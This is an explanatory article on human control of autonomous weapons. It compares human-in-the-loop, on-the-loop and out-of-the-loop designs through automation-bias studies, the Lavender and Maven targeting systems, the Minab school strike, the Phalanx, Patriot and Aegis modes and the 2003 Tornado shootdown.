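# Human control of autonomous weapons: in-the-loop, on-the-loop and ask-first designs, and the levels-of-autonomy trade-off

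## How the work of an attack is divided between people and machines

An autonomous weapon is one that can find and attack targets without further help once a person has switched it on. Warships have for decades carried defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defences, on ships or on land. Armed forces, governments and campaigners disagree about how much of an attack a machine should carry out and when a person must have a say.

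They also disagree about how to define an autonomous weapon. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found twelve official definitions, some so demanding that no existing weapon would meet them. The 2018 British definition required a machine that understands "higher-level intent", and the 2016 French one covered only future systems. It is more useful to start with who or what does each part of an attack.

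### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the sequence from detecting a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. Scharre and Horowitz describe a typical modern engagement, in which a fighter pilot attacks an aircraft too far away to see.

The fighter's radar detects an object, and a computer tracks it by linking successive radar returns to work out its course and speed. To identify the object, the pilot relies heavily on the machine, which provides no picture of the other aircraft, only its height, its speed, and whether it returns the coded signal that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. The pilot has to interpret this information in light of what else is happening in the area. Selection means picking out this aircraft, or this group of aircraft, as the target. The pilot then decides whether to attack, given the orders in force and the law, and if so, fires.

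At that point the machine takes over much of the work again. Some missiles lock on to the target before launch. Others fly to a point in the sky, switch on a seeker (the sensor that guides them in) and home in on whatever matching target they detect there. The pilot has to time and aim the second type so that the seeker will have only the intended aircraft in view. The last step is to assess whether the missile hit and whether another is needed.

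A person or a machine can do almost any step of an attack. A soldier with a rifle does all of them. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on ships as a last defence against missiles, is at the other extreme. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, 2011) quotes the Navy's description of the gun as searching, detecting, evaluating, tracking, engaging and assessing the kill. A fighter pilot is somewhere in between, because machines do most of the steps but the pilot chooses the target and decides whether to shoot.

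A person selects a target and then decides whether to attack it, but in a machine working alone these two steps tend to become one. Its designers describe what a target looks like to the sensors, the machine compares what it senses with that description, and a match triggers the attack. Policy documents therefore combine the steps in the phrase "select and engage", where "engage" means only "attack". Under the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further input from an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same test. Its definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, specifies that selecting includes the earlier steps of searching, detecting, identifying and tracking.

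A homing missile does not meet this test if a person chose its target. The Pentagon accepts the choice of an individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but considers a type of target, such as any tank of a certain model, too broad. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is hard to say whether a person or the drones selected those targets.

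### Automatic and autonomous

Engineers often distinguish "automatic" machines from "autonomous" ones. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) bases the distinction on who works out the path. An automatic system follows a path that someone has given it and corrects for small disturbances, but it cannot choose a goal or work out a path to one. An autonomous system receives a goal from a person and chooses its own behaviour to reach it, including in situations that nobody predicted. An autopilot that holds a heading in gusty wind is automatic in this sense. A drone would be autonomous if it took an order to search a valley and planned its own route, changing it as the weather changed.

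An autonomous system's freedom makes it somewhat less predictable. Under NATO's definitions, also in Taddeo and Blanchard's collection, an automated system has a "predictable outcome", while an autonomous system's course of action may be unpredictable.

All this describes how sophisticated a machine is, which Scharre and Horowitz insist on separating from how much control a person has over it. A mine is just a mechanical switch and a charge, yet once someone has laid it, nobody decides whom it kills. A very advanced target-recognition program may only put a suggestion on a screen. They add that the task matters as much as the machine. A toaster also runs on a simple switch without supervision, but people don't worry about the task it performs. With weapons, the task in dispute is selecting and engaging targets.

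### Why armed forces want autonomy

The oldest reason for giving machines part of the work is speed. Scharre and Horowitz write that rockets and missiles can arrive too quickly for a crew to approve each shot and still defend itself effectively. Some ground vehicles also carry systems that fire at incoming rockets automatically, for the same reason. Marchant and colleagues expected the problem to spread as weapons became faster and more complex and human decisions slowed the process down. They cite an army writer's forecast of weapons "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct.

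A remotely piloted aircraft is useless, or even dangerous, when its pilot cannot reach it by radio, so enemies jam the signal. Radio also works badly in caves and under water, as the Pentagon's planners noted in 2011. Just Security describes two different responses to lost links in the war in Ukraine. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopter drones against airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final targets, but each drone could adjust its flight and carry on after losing the signal. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the Russian V2U, a drone that dives into its target, can find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. A jammed link is therefore a reason to let the machine finish an attack. Whether it is also a reason to let the machine choose the target depends on whether a person could have chosen one before the link failed.

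Drones have needed many people to operate them. In 2011 the US Air Force was working towards 65 round-the-clock drone patrols, which would need 1,750 pilots, or about 27 per patrol, according to its figures in the Department of Defense roadmap. Watching the footage also took up analysts' time. General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained of an analyst who "stares at Death TV for hours on end" waiting for something to move. Companies now sell systems meant to reduce the number of people needed. Anduril, a US arms maker, advertises teams of drones commanded by one operator.

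Most of the labour goes into flying and watching, which weakens the argument that a shortage of people justifies autonomous attack. *Keeping the Human Involved*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on remotely piloted aircraft, wanted one pilot in charge of a fleet of small aircraft that could largely operate on their own. He still wanted a person to decide on airstrikes.

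### Attacks on the wrong target

The law of war limits whom and what an armed force may attack, and two of its rules come up constantly in the debate about autonomous weapons. *Distinction* means that a force may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or their property. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a legitimate target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose an enemy parks a missile launcher beside a block of flats. Distinction permits an attack on the launcher, but proportionality may forbid it in the evening, when the residents are at home, and allow it at noon, when most of them are out.

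Applying the rule of distinction is largely a matter of telling lawful targets from protected people and objects, although a wounded or surrendering soldier, who is also protected, may look much like one who is still fighting. The rule of proportionality requires someone to weigh civilian lives against a military gain whose size depends on the commander's plans, which sensors cannot detect. Taddeo and Blanchard report general agreement that autonomous weapons must comply with both rules, but no agreement on whether they can.

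An *unintended engagement* is an attack on a person or object that those responsible did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense also counts damage to bystanders beyond what the law, the orders in force and the commander's intent allow. An unintended engagement is not the same as an unlawful attack. A crew that mistakenly shoots down an aircraft from its own side has not broken the rule of distinction, because the pilot is a combatant. A commander who orders the shelling of a village market has committed a war crime, but the engagement was intended.

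The Pentagon traces such failures to many causes, including software errors, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking, human error and poor interaction between operator and machine. Its stated aim is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. The policy expressly does not ask for a perfect record, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

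### In, on and out of the loop

A person's role in an attack is usually described in relation to the loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a *human in the loop*, the weapon cannot attack a target until a person approves that attack. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop individual attacks after the weapon is activated.

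It is unclear who first applied these terms to weapons. Engineers had long spoken of a "man in the loop" when a person was part of a control system. The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor how machines carried out certain decisions. The three-way division became widely known through *Losing Humanity*, a report that Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published in November 2012 to argue for a ban. Within days, the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive, which used other names for much the same categories.

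The Pentagon's terms and Human Rights Watch's overlap but don't match exactly. A weapon with a human in the loop is roughly what the Pentagon calls "semi-autonomous". In a review of the directive, Human Rights Watch (2013) paired its on-the-loop weapon with the Pentagon's "human-supervised" one, now called "operator-supervised". The Pentagon uses "autonomous" for every weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, even under supervision. Human Rights Watch reserves "fully autonomous" for out-of-the-loop weapons and those whose supervision is too limited to be meaningful. A closely supervised missile defence system is therefore autonomous by the Pentagon's definition but not "fully autonomous" by Human Rights Watch's.

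The terms describe how a force uses a machine as well as how engineers built it. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an "operator on the loop". But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop.

### A ship and an incoming object

Suppose a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. It then arrives in just over 90 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or in 40 seconds at 700 metres per second. The crew and its machines must complete the entire engagement in that time. The object on the screen may also be a friendly jet returning low with a broken transponder. The ship has one automatic gun,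 which the navy could have set up in three ways.

| What happens | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything appears | The crew switches the system on | The crew sets the rules for firing and turns on the automatic mode | The crew sets the rules for firing and turns on the automatic mode |
| The computer classes the object as a hostile missile | The gun aims and waits; an officer sees a request to fire | The gun aims and prepares to fire; an officer sees this on a console | The gun aims and prepares to fire |
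| The officer does nothing | The gun does not fire | The gun fires | The gun fires |
| The officer believes the object is friendly | The officer refuses approval | The officer must press "stop" in time | The officer has no way to stop the gun |
| A second object appears | The officer must give a new approval | The gun attacks it too, unless the officer steps in | The gun attacks it too |

The machine does nearly the same work in all three columns. Only the officer's role changes, and that role determines what happens when the officer is distracted or uncertain. If the officer is in the loop, the ship goes undefended, whereas if the officer is on the loop, the shot goes ahead.

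In the last column, people still make choices, but earlier, when they write the rules for firing and decide where and when to turn the system on. Navies keep someone at the console of real ship defences, so a closer match for this column is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into enemy radars. The crew that launches it knows what sort of target it will attack, but not which one.

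## Human in the loop, where a person approves each attack

A weapon with a human in the loop needs a person's approval for each attack. The definition doesn't limit what the machine does before that, so it can search an area, pick out a target, choose a missile and aim it. A military can therefore automate nearly the whole engagement and still truthfully say that a human is in the loop.

When asked about AI, armed forces often say that a human stays in the loop. The US military says AI speeds up the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) while humans make the final decision, Task & Purpose reports. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that approval alone may not give people control over decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

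### Which loop?

The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, is a good test of the definition because the pilot approves the launch but may have turned for home by the time the missile's radar finds an aircraft. Like some other missiles, it switches on its own seeker, in this case a radar, only near the end of the flight. The fighter can send it corrections on the way.

A person is in the loop for the launch, but not for the sensing and steering that lead to the hit. For the Pentagon, it is enough that the pilot chose the target aircraft. That seems reasonable, but a pilot can also fire an AMRAAM without a radar track, roughly towards the enemy, and let it attack the first aircraft its own radar picks up. The pilot has then approved a launch but not an attack on any particular aircraft, and the one the missile finds could be an airliner.

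An approval therefore has to be for a specific target. It also has to be for a specific time, because it is based on conditions when the person gave it. Little changes during an AMRAAM's flight, which usually lasts no more than a couple of minutes. A cruise missile can fly for over an hour, towards coordinates that a planner may have approved months before, and the building there may have new occupants by the time it arrives.

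The person bases their approval on the information they are given, which may be detailed or sparse. By the usual definition, an officer is in the loop whether they see live video, a recent satellite image, the reasons for the machine's suggestion and a map of nearby homes, or just a row of coordinates and a button.

The statement "A human approved the strike" would be true even if a commander had signed a list of 500 coordinates a month earlier. An inquiry can check a more specific statement, such as this one about an imaginary strike: "At 14:05 the watch officer approved one missile against the truck in the north corner of the yard, after watching soldiers load rockets onto it."

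### What approval should achieve

One reason to require approval is that somebody should answer for each attack. Representative Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would have the Pentagon identify the commander or operator responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force with an autonomous or AI-enabled system. A signature is enough for that purpose. Preventing mistaken attacks takes more, and the argument that approval does so has four premises:

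1. The person sees the facts that show whether the target is the right one.
2. The person has time to weigh them.
3. The person is free to refuse.
4. The person judges independently of the machine.

If all these conditions hold, the person will catch some of the machine's mistakes before they kill anyone. But requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee any of the conditions. A force has to meet each one through the way it organizes the work.

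Human Rights Watch (2026) explains that the customary law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sometimes the available images are not enough to establish this. In 2019, while US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, an American program called Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the survivor told NPR that the three men in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the commander approved the attack without knowing who was in the vehicle.

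The time a person has to review an attack depends on the target. A ship's crew has a minute or two at most to respond to a sea-skimming missile. A building does not move, so a shortage of time to check it is usually the result of policy. That shortage is predictable, because speed is much of what armed forces want from AI. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) presents the military case that AI handles information at a scale and speed no human team can match, and that a force gains an advantage by deciding faster than its enemy. Careful review slows decisions and so reduces that advantage.

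An officer's freedom to refuse an attack is harder to observe. An officer with full authority to refuse may still have to explain each refusal, but can approve an attack with a click. If superiors count the targets a unit produces each day, the officer has another reason to approve.

### Experiments on deference to machines

Most of the research examines the assumption that people judge independently of the machine. Two experiments on decisions about the use of force have tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

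In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online play a drone operator. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to identify it as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its own opinion, which was random, and the participant could keep or change the answer before deciding whether to fire.

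When the robot disagreed, participants reversed both their identification and their decision to kill in most cases. Their first answers had been right about 70% of the time, and the robot's advice lowered their accuracy towards 50%, the level expected by chance. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In the online experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one.

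The task favoured the robot because participants had to rely on their memory of a brief image and could not look again. They had some reason to listen to a second observer who might have seen better. An officer with the picture still on the screen is in a stronger position. Still, the experiment shows that a person who is unsure will often give up a correct judgement for worthless advice, even when the decision is about killing.

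Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft alone and then again after receiving a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, to show who switched answers. The adviser's supposed level of testing and training also varied, and a control group received no advice.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected how much people deferred. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse reviewers than no course. It is uncertain whether they do, because Horowitz and Kahn deliberately studied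 the general public rather than experts, whose earlier training might have affected the results.

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, provides evidence against the earlier finding of overtrust. Participants who had a robot adviser often questioned its right to advise them at all. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. But people may drift towards a machine's answer without noticing, and what they write afterwards won't reveal it. The study also concerned ethical advice, whereas targeting staff need the computer mainly for factual questions. People may resist a computer's view on whether it is right to sacrifice one life for several and still accept its view on whether a building is a barracks.

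Deferring to an AI can also affect people's judgment after they stop using it. In one of the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), a study unrelated to weapons, people classified images with help from an AI that made a systematic error. They kept making the same error after the researchers removed the AI, and extended it to ambiguous images. So a reviewer who has worked with a flawed system for months may not judge attacks independently even after switching it off.

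The harm from deferring to a machine depends on whether the machine or the human reviewer is more accurate. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Analysts who defer to such a system become less accurate. The figures are two years old, though, and image recognition has improved since. If a machine outperformed its reviewers, the danger would be that they stop checking its output and miss its rarer errors.

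### Lavender

None of these experiments reproduces the work of an officer who has to approve dozens of targets a day. The best-known account of such work concerns Lavender, a system that Israel used in the war in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, *'Lavender'* (2024), draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

By their account, Lavender drew on mass surveillance of Gaza's population and scored individuals from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and judged the system right about 90% of the time. The army then gave officers sweeping permission to rely on it. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man. He said he had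 "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another described superiors shouting for more targets.

At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five weeks of eight-hour days. At an hour each, the list would take 20 people most of a year. Checking a sample of a few hundred names was no substitute for longer reviews, because a sample shows roughly how many people are on the list by mistake but not which ones. At a 10% error rate, up to 3,700 people would be wrongly marked, and 20-second reviews would find almost none of them unless they were women.

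The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Both sides therefore agree that the system exists and that a person approves attacks. The 37,000 names, the 20 seconds and the 10% come from anonymous officers who spoke from direct experience, but there are no public records to check these figures against.

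### Maven in the 2026 war on Iran

The United States has been more open about its own system, Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a program to search drone footage for possible hideouts. In 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for American air strikes in the Middle East. According to Airwars, this was the military's first such statement about individual strikes.

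Maven has since become a planning tool as well. The software company Palantir makes it under the name Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it works, based largely on a public talk by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The system merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. When a commander picks a target on the screen, the system identifies the unit best placed to strike it and proposes courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. The commander chooses one with a click. After the attack, the system can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

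Accounts differ on what large language models contribute to targeting. Klare writes that commanders could use Maven together with Anthropic's model Claude to generate target lists by type and rank them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not create targets directly.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours using Maven. The White House said the United States struck over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

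The pace of strikes is weak evidence of the quality of review unless one also knows how many people reviewed the targets and for how long. Critics nevertheless take such numbers as proof that nobody can have checked the targets properly. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers work in parallel. Fifty of them on duty round the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target, and planners had examined many of the sites long before the war.

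Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, nevertheless told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that "mistakes will be made". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, presented speed as a benefit, saying that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

### The school in Minab

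On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation whose sources knew the findings of the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Satellite images had for years shown walls between the school and the base, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some analysts noticed the change, but it never reached the main targeting database. Senator Kaine's office wrote to the defense secretary that one analyst had reportedly questioned the site's status as early as 2019, and that the military had kept revalidating it as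 a target. According to The Decoder, other staff did not see the analyst's note because the computer systems were not connected.

Central Command officers then set the coordinates for the strike from the outdated record. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably after an intelligence error on the target list. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the UN mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact and saw reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. If the inquiry's account is right, this was an unintended engagement even though the missiles went where the planners aimed them, because the planners meant to hit part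 of a naval base and the building had long since stopped being part of it.

As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had still not published its findings, so all of this relies on leaks, satellite images and outside investigators. But the claim that the record was outdated is well supported, because several news organizations confirmed it through their own sources among officials.

AI's part is much less certain. Bloomberg's sources said Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarizes the Bloomberg report. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the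 attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a person had made the final decision, though this was his own assessment, not the inquiry's.

The Times, quoted by Klare, reported that other officials thought the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology". In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers and people familiar with the campaign say the compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners select long in advance. Military lawyers review the list of such targets, and analysts normally recheck each one in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti thinks AI would probably have avoided this mistake, since comparing old and new satellite images, or a simple internet search, could have exposed it.

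These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People failed to correct a record, Maven may have turned that record into a recommendation, and people approved it. It is still disputed whether the recommendation made anyone check less carefully than they would have checked a list from a human colleague. Settling that requires testimony from the people involved and the records of their work.

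Even so, the approval failed in ways that match the premises. The reviewers lacked the decisive fact, although their own side had known it since 2019. They were also in a hurry. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about severely outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency". *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that those warnings were built into the software for developing targets. If that is correct, part of the failure was the reverse of automation bias, because people overrode the software's warning.

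Human review also wasn't independent, a problem the experiments don't capture. Holbrook's participants had formed their own view before the robot spoke. A reviewer at Central Command who distrusted Maven and checked the official database would have found the same wrong entry. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all consult one record. Beyer's bill would address this by requiring a commander or operator, for five years, to verify each target against a secondary source.

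That source could itself be a machine. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for a person to examine. This is a sensible use of AI, as long as the person has the time and authority to delay a strike.

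It also takes people whose job is to look for civilians. ProPublica found that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one before the military refilled a handful of posts, and Bloomberg reported that such specialists never assessed the Minab site. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this type of error. He was less concerned with whether a human or a machine makes the decision than with whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Cohen reports that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

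## Human on the loop, where the weapon acts unless a person stops it

A ship under missile attack has only seconds to respond, too little time for a proper target check, which can take hours. Navies therefore use weapons with a human on the loop, which fire unless a supervisor stops them, even if the supervisor is unsure. According to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017), this arrangement allows human control but doesn't guarantee it, because the supervisors may be dead, distracted or overloaded with data.

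Armed forces accept the risk that a slow veto might let the weapon shoot down a friendly aircraft, because they could lose the ship while waiting for someone to approve a shot. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how often the machine is wrong and how often a supervisor can catch its mistakes.

### Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis

Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis, all on ARI's list of weapons with autonomous functions, divide the work differently.

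Once a person switches it on, Phalanx in its automatic mode does nearly everything itself. One radar searches for objects closing on the ship, and a computer uses their speed and course to identify which are threats. A second radar tracks both the target and the outgoing shells so that the gun can correct its aim. The crew can order Phalanx to hold fire.

The US Army uses the same gun on land, under the name C-RAM, to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes it as a weapon with a human in the loop. The computer marks off a zone around each friendly aircraft where the gun may not fire, and an operator confirms that the object is a rocket or mortar shell before authorizing the shot. The Strategist describes C-RAM as an on-the-loop weapon with an "Abort" button. The hardware permits both kinds of control, so the correct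 description depends on the mode in use.

Patriot is the US Army's main longer-range defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two of its operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer detects and classifies objects but cannot fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in both modes.

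Patriot's engineers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Commanders would have tolerated many errors in a nuclear war. But Patriot works lower down, in crowded air, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence what the computer does. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for step-by-step human control. The Army was pleased with the automatic mode's results and, by Hawley's account, came to rely on it more than it deserved.

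Aegis, the radar and missile system on US cruisers and destroyers, has four settings. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes seeing them in use at a Navy simulation centre.

| Weapon and mode | What the computer does | What it takes to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | The whole engagement | Nothing more; the crew can halt it |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Detects, tracks and classifies | An operator authorizes the shot |
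| Patriot, automatic | The whole engagement | Nothing more; an operator can halt it |
| Aegis, manual | Shows tracks on the screen | Sailors work out the shot and press a button |
| Aegis, Semi-Auto | Works out part of the shot | A person decides to fire |
| Aegis, Auto SM | Works out more of the shot | A person decides to fire |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | The whole engagement | Nothing more; a person can stop it |

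A captain can mix these settings, for example Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles. The crew writes the rules months before a deployment and tests them on arrival, with the weapons disabled, to see whether anything in the area would trigger the rules.

In the simulation, the crew took well under a minute to fire in manual mode, less than half as long in Semi-Auto, and only a few seconds in Auto-Special. Even in Auto-Special, an officer kept a hand on the key that controls power to the launchers, switching it on for the shot and off immediately afterwards. In one run the crew also destroyed their own missile in flight. Turning the key on amounts to approving the shot, provided the officer knows the computer will fire at once. A Patriot crew in 2003 had a similar safeguard but did not know that theirs would.

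### How long a veto lasts

If a radar detects a missile 50 miles away, travelling at about a mile a second (nearly five times the speed of sound), the missile will arrive in 50 seconds. The supervisor has much less time than that. In this example, the defenders want to destroy the missile at least 5 miles out, with an interceptor that averages half a mile a second. The delays in the table are illustrative guesses.

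| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the missile at 50 miles | – | 50 |
| Last 5 miles, which the missile must not reach | 5 | 45 |
| Interceptor leaves the launcher and flies 5 miles | 12 | 33 |
| Computer confirms the track and classifies it | 6 | 27 |
| Alert appears; the officer notices and reads it | 5 | 22 |

The officer has 22 seconds to decide whether the machine has made a mistake and act on that decision. That may be enough time for a single object, but with four objects on the screen the officer has five and a half seconds for each.

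If the missile flew twice as fast, the officer would have no time to decide whether to veto. The missile would cover the 45 miles in 22.5 seconds, but the interceptor, the computer and the officer would still need their 23 seconds. Such speeds are extreme, but so is the assumption of 50 miles' warning. According to Defense Industry Daily, a missile flying at three times the speed of sound hits a ship 45 seconds after appearing on its radar. Engineers can shorten the time the computer needs, but the time the officer needs is hard to reduce.

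An automatic weapon also need not wait until the last useful moment to fire. In the example, if it fires as soon as the computer has classified the missile, the officer has no time to prevent the launch. The interceptor meets the missile about 29 seconds later, so after taking 5 seconds to notice the alert, the officer has about 24 seconds to abort. The Phalanx gun fires shells, which nobody can recall, and it reaches only about 1.5 kilometres, a distance that a missile at 700 metres per second covers in roughly two seconds. A crew that wants to spare an aircraft has to order the gun to hold fire before the aircraft comes into range.

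A person has only a nominal veto over a particular shot when recognizing an error takes longer than the weapon allows. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, concludes that on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons differ only in degree. It counts Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as out of the loop in practice because no person can monitor and react as fast as they do.

That is often right for the first shot, but it is less convincing for later ones. Scharre measures the danger of a weapon partly by the harm it can do between when it starts to fail and when somebody corrects it. If a faulty weapon fires every 5 seconds and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to realize what is happening, it fires about six wrong shots. Without a supervisor, it keeps firing until it runs out of ammunition or targets.

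### The British Tornado

Having time to intervene helps little if the supervisor lacks the information to recognize a mistake. Two incidents involving US Army Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are examples of this.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent, at a little under 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its screen for an anti-radiation missile, the type that homes in on radars. It appeared to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to act. It fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

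The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The computer recognized anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

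The aircraft's identification system had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board lists this isolation as "autonomous" operation, a term that has misled some readers because here it has nothing to do with automatic fire.

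The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crews practised recognizing generic threats, not the ones specific to Iraq, and had little training in spotting false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing.

Later writers often cite the Tornado shootdown as a failure of a veto. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* uses both Patriot shootdowns as examples of errors caused by a short time to veto. But according to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and the operator authorized the shot. The British summary also describes a crew that decided to fire, and *Army of None* adds that the decision fell to a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The Tornado's crew therefore died under the supposedly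 safer design, in which a person must authorize each shot. They would probably have survived if the operators had done nothing, but the operators' whole training pushed them to act.

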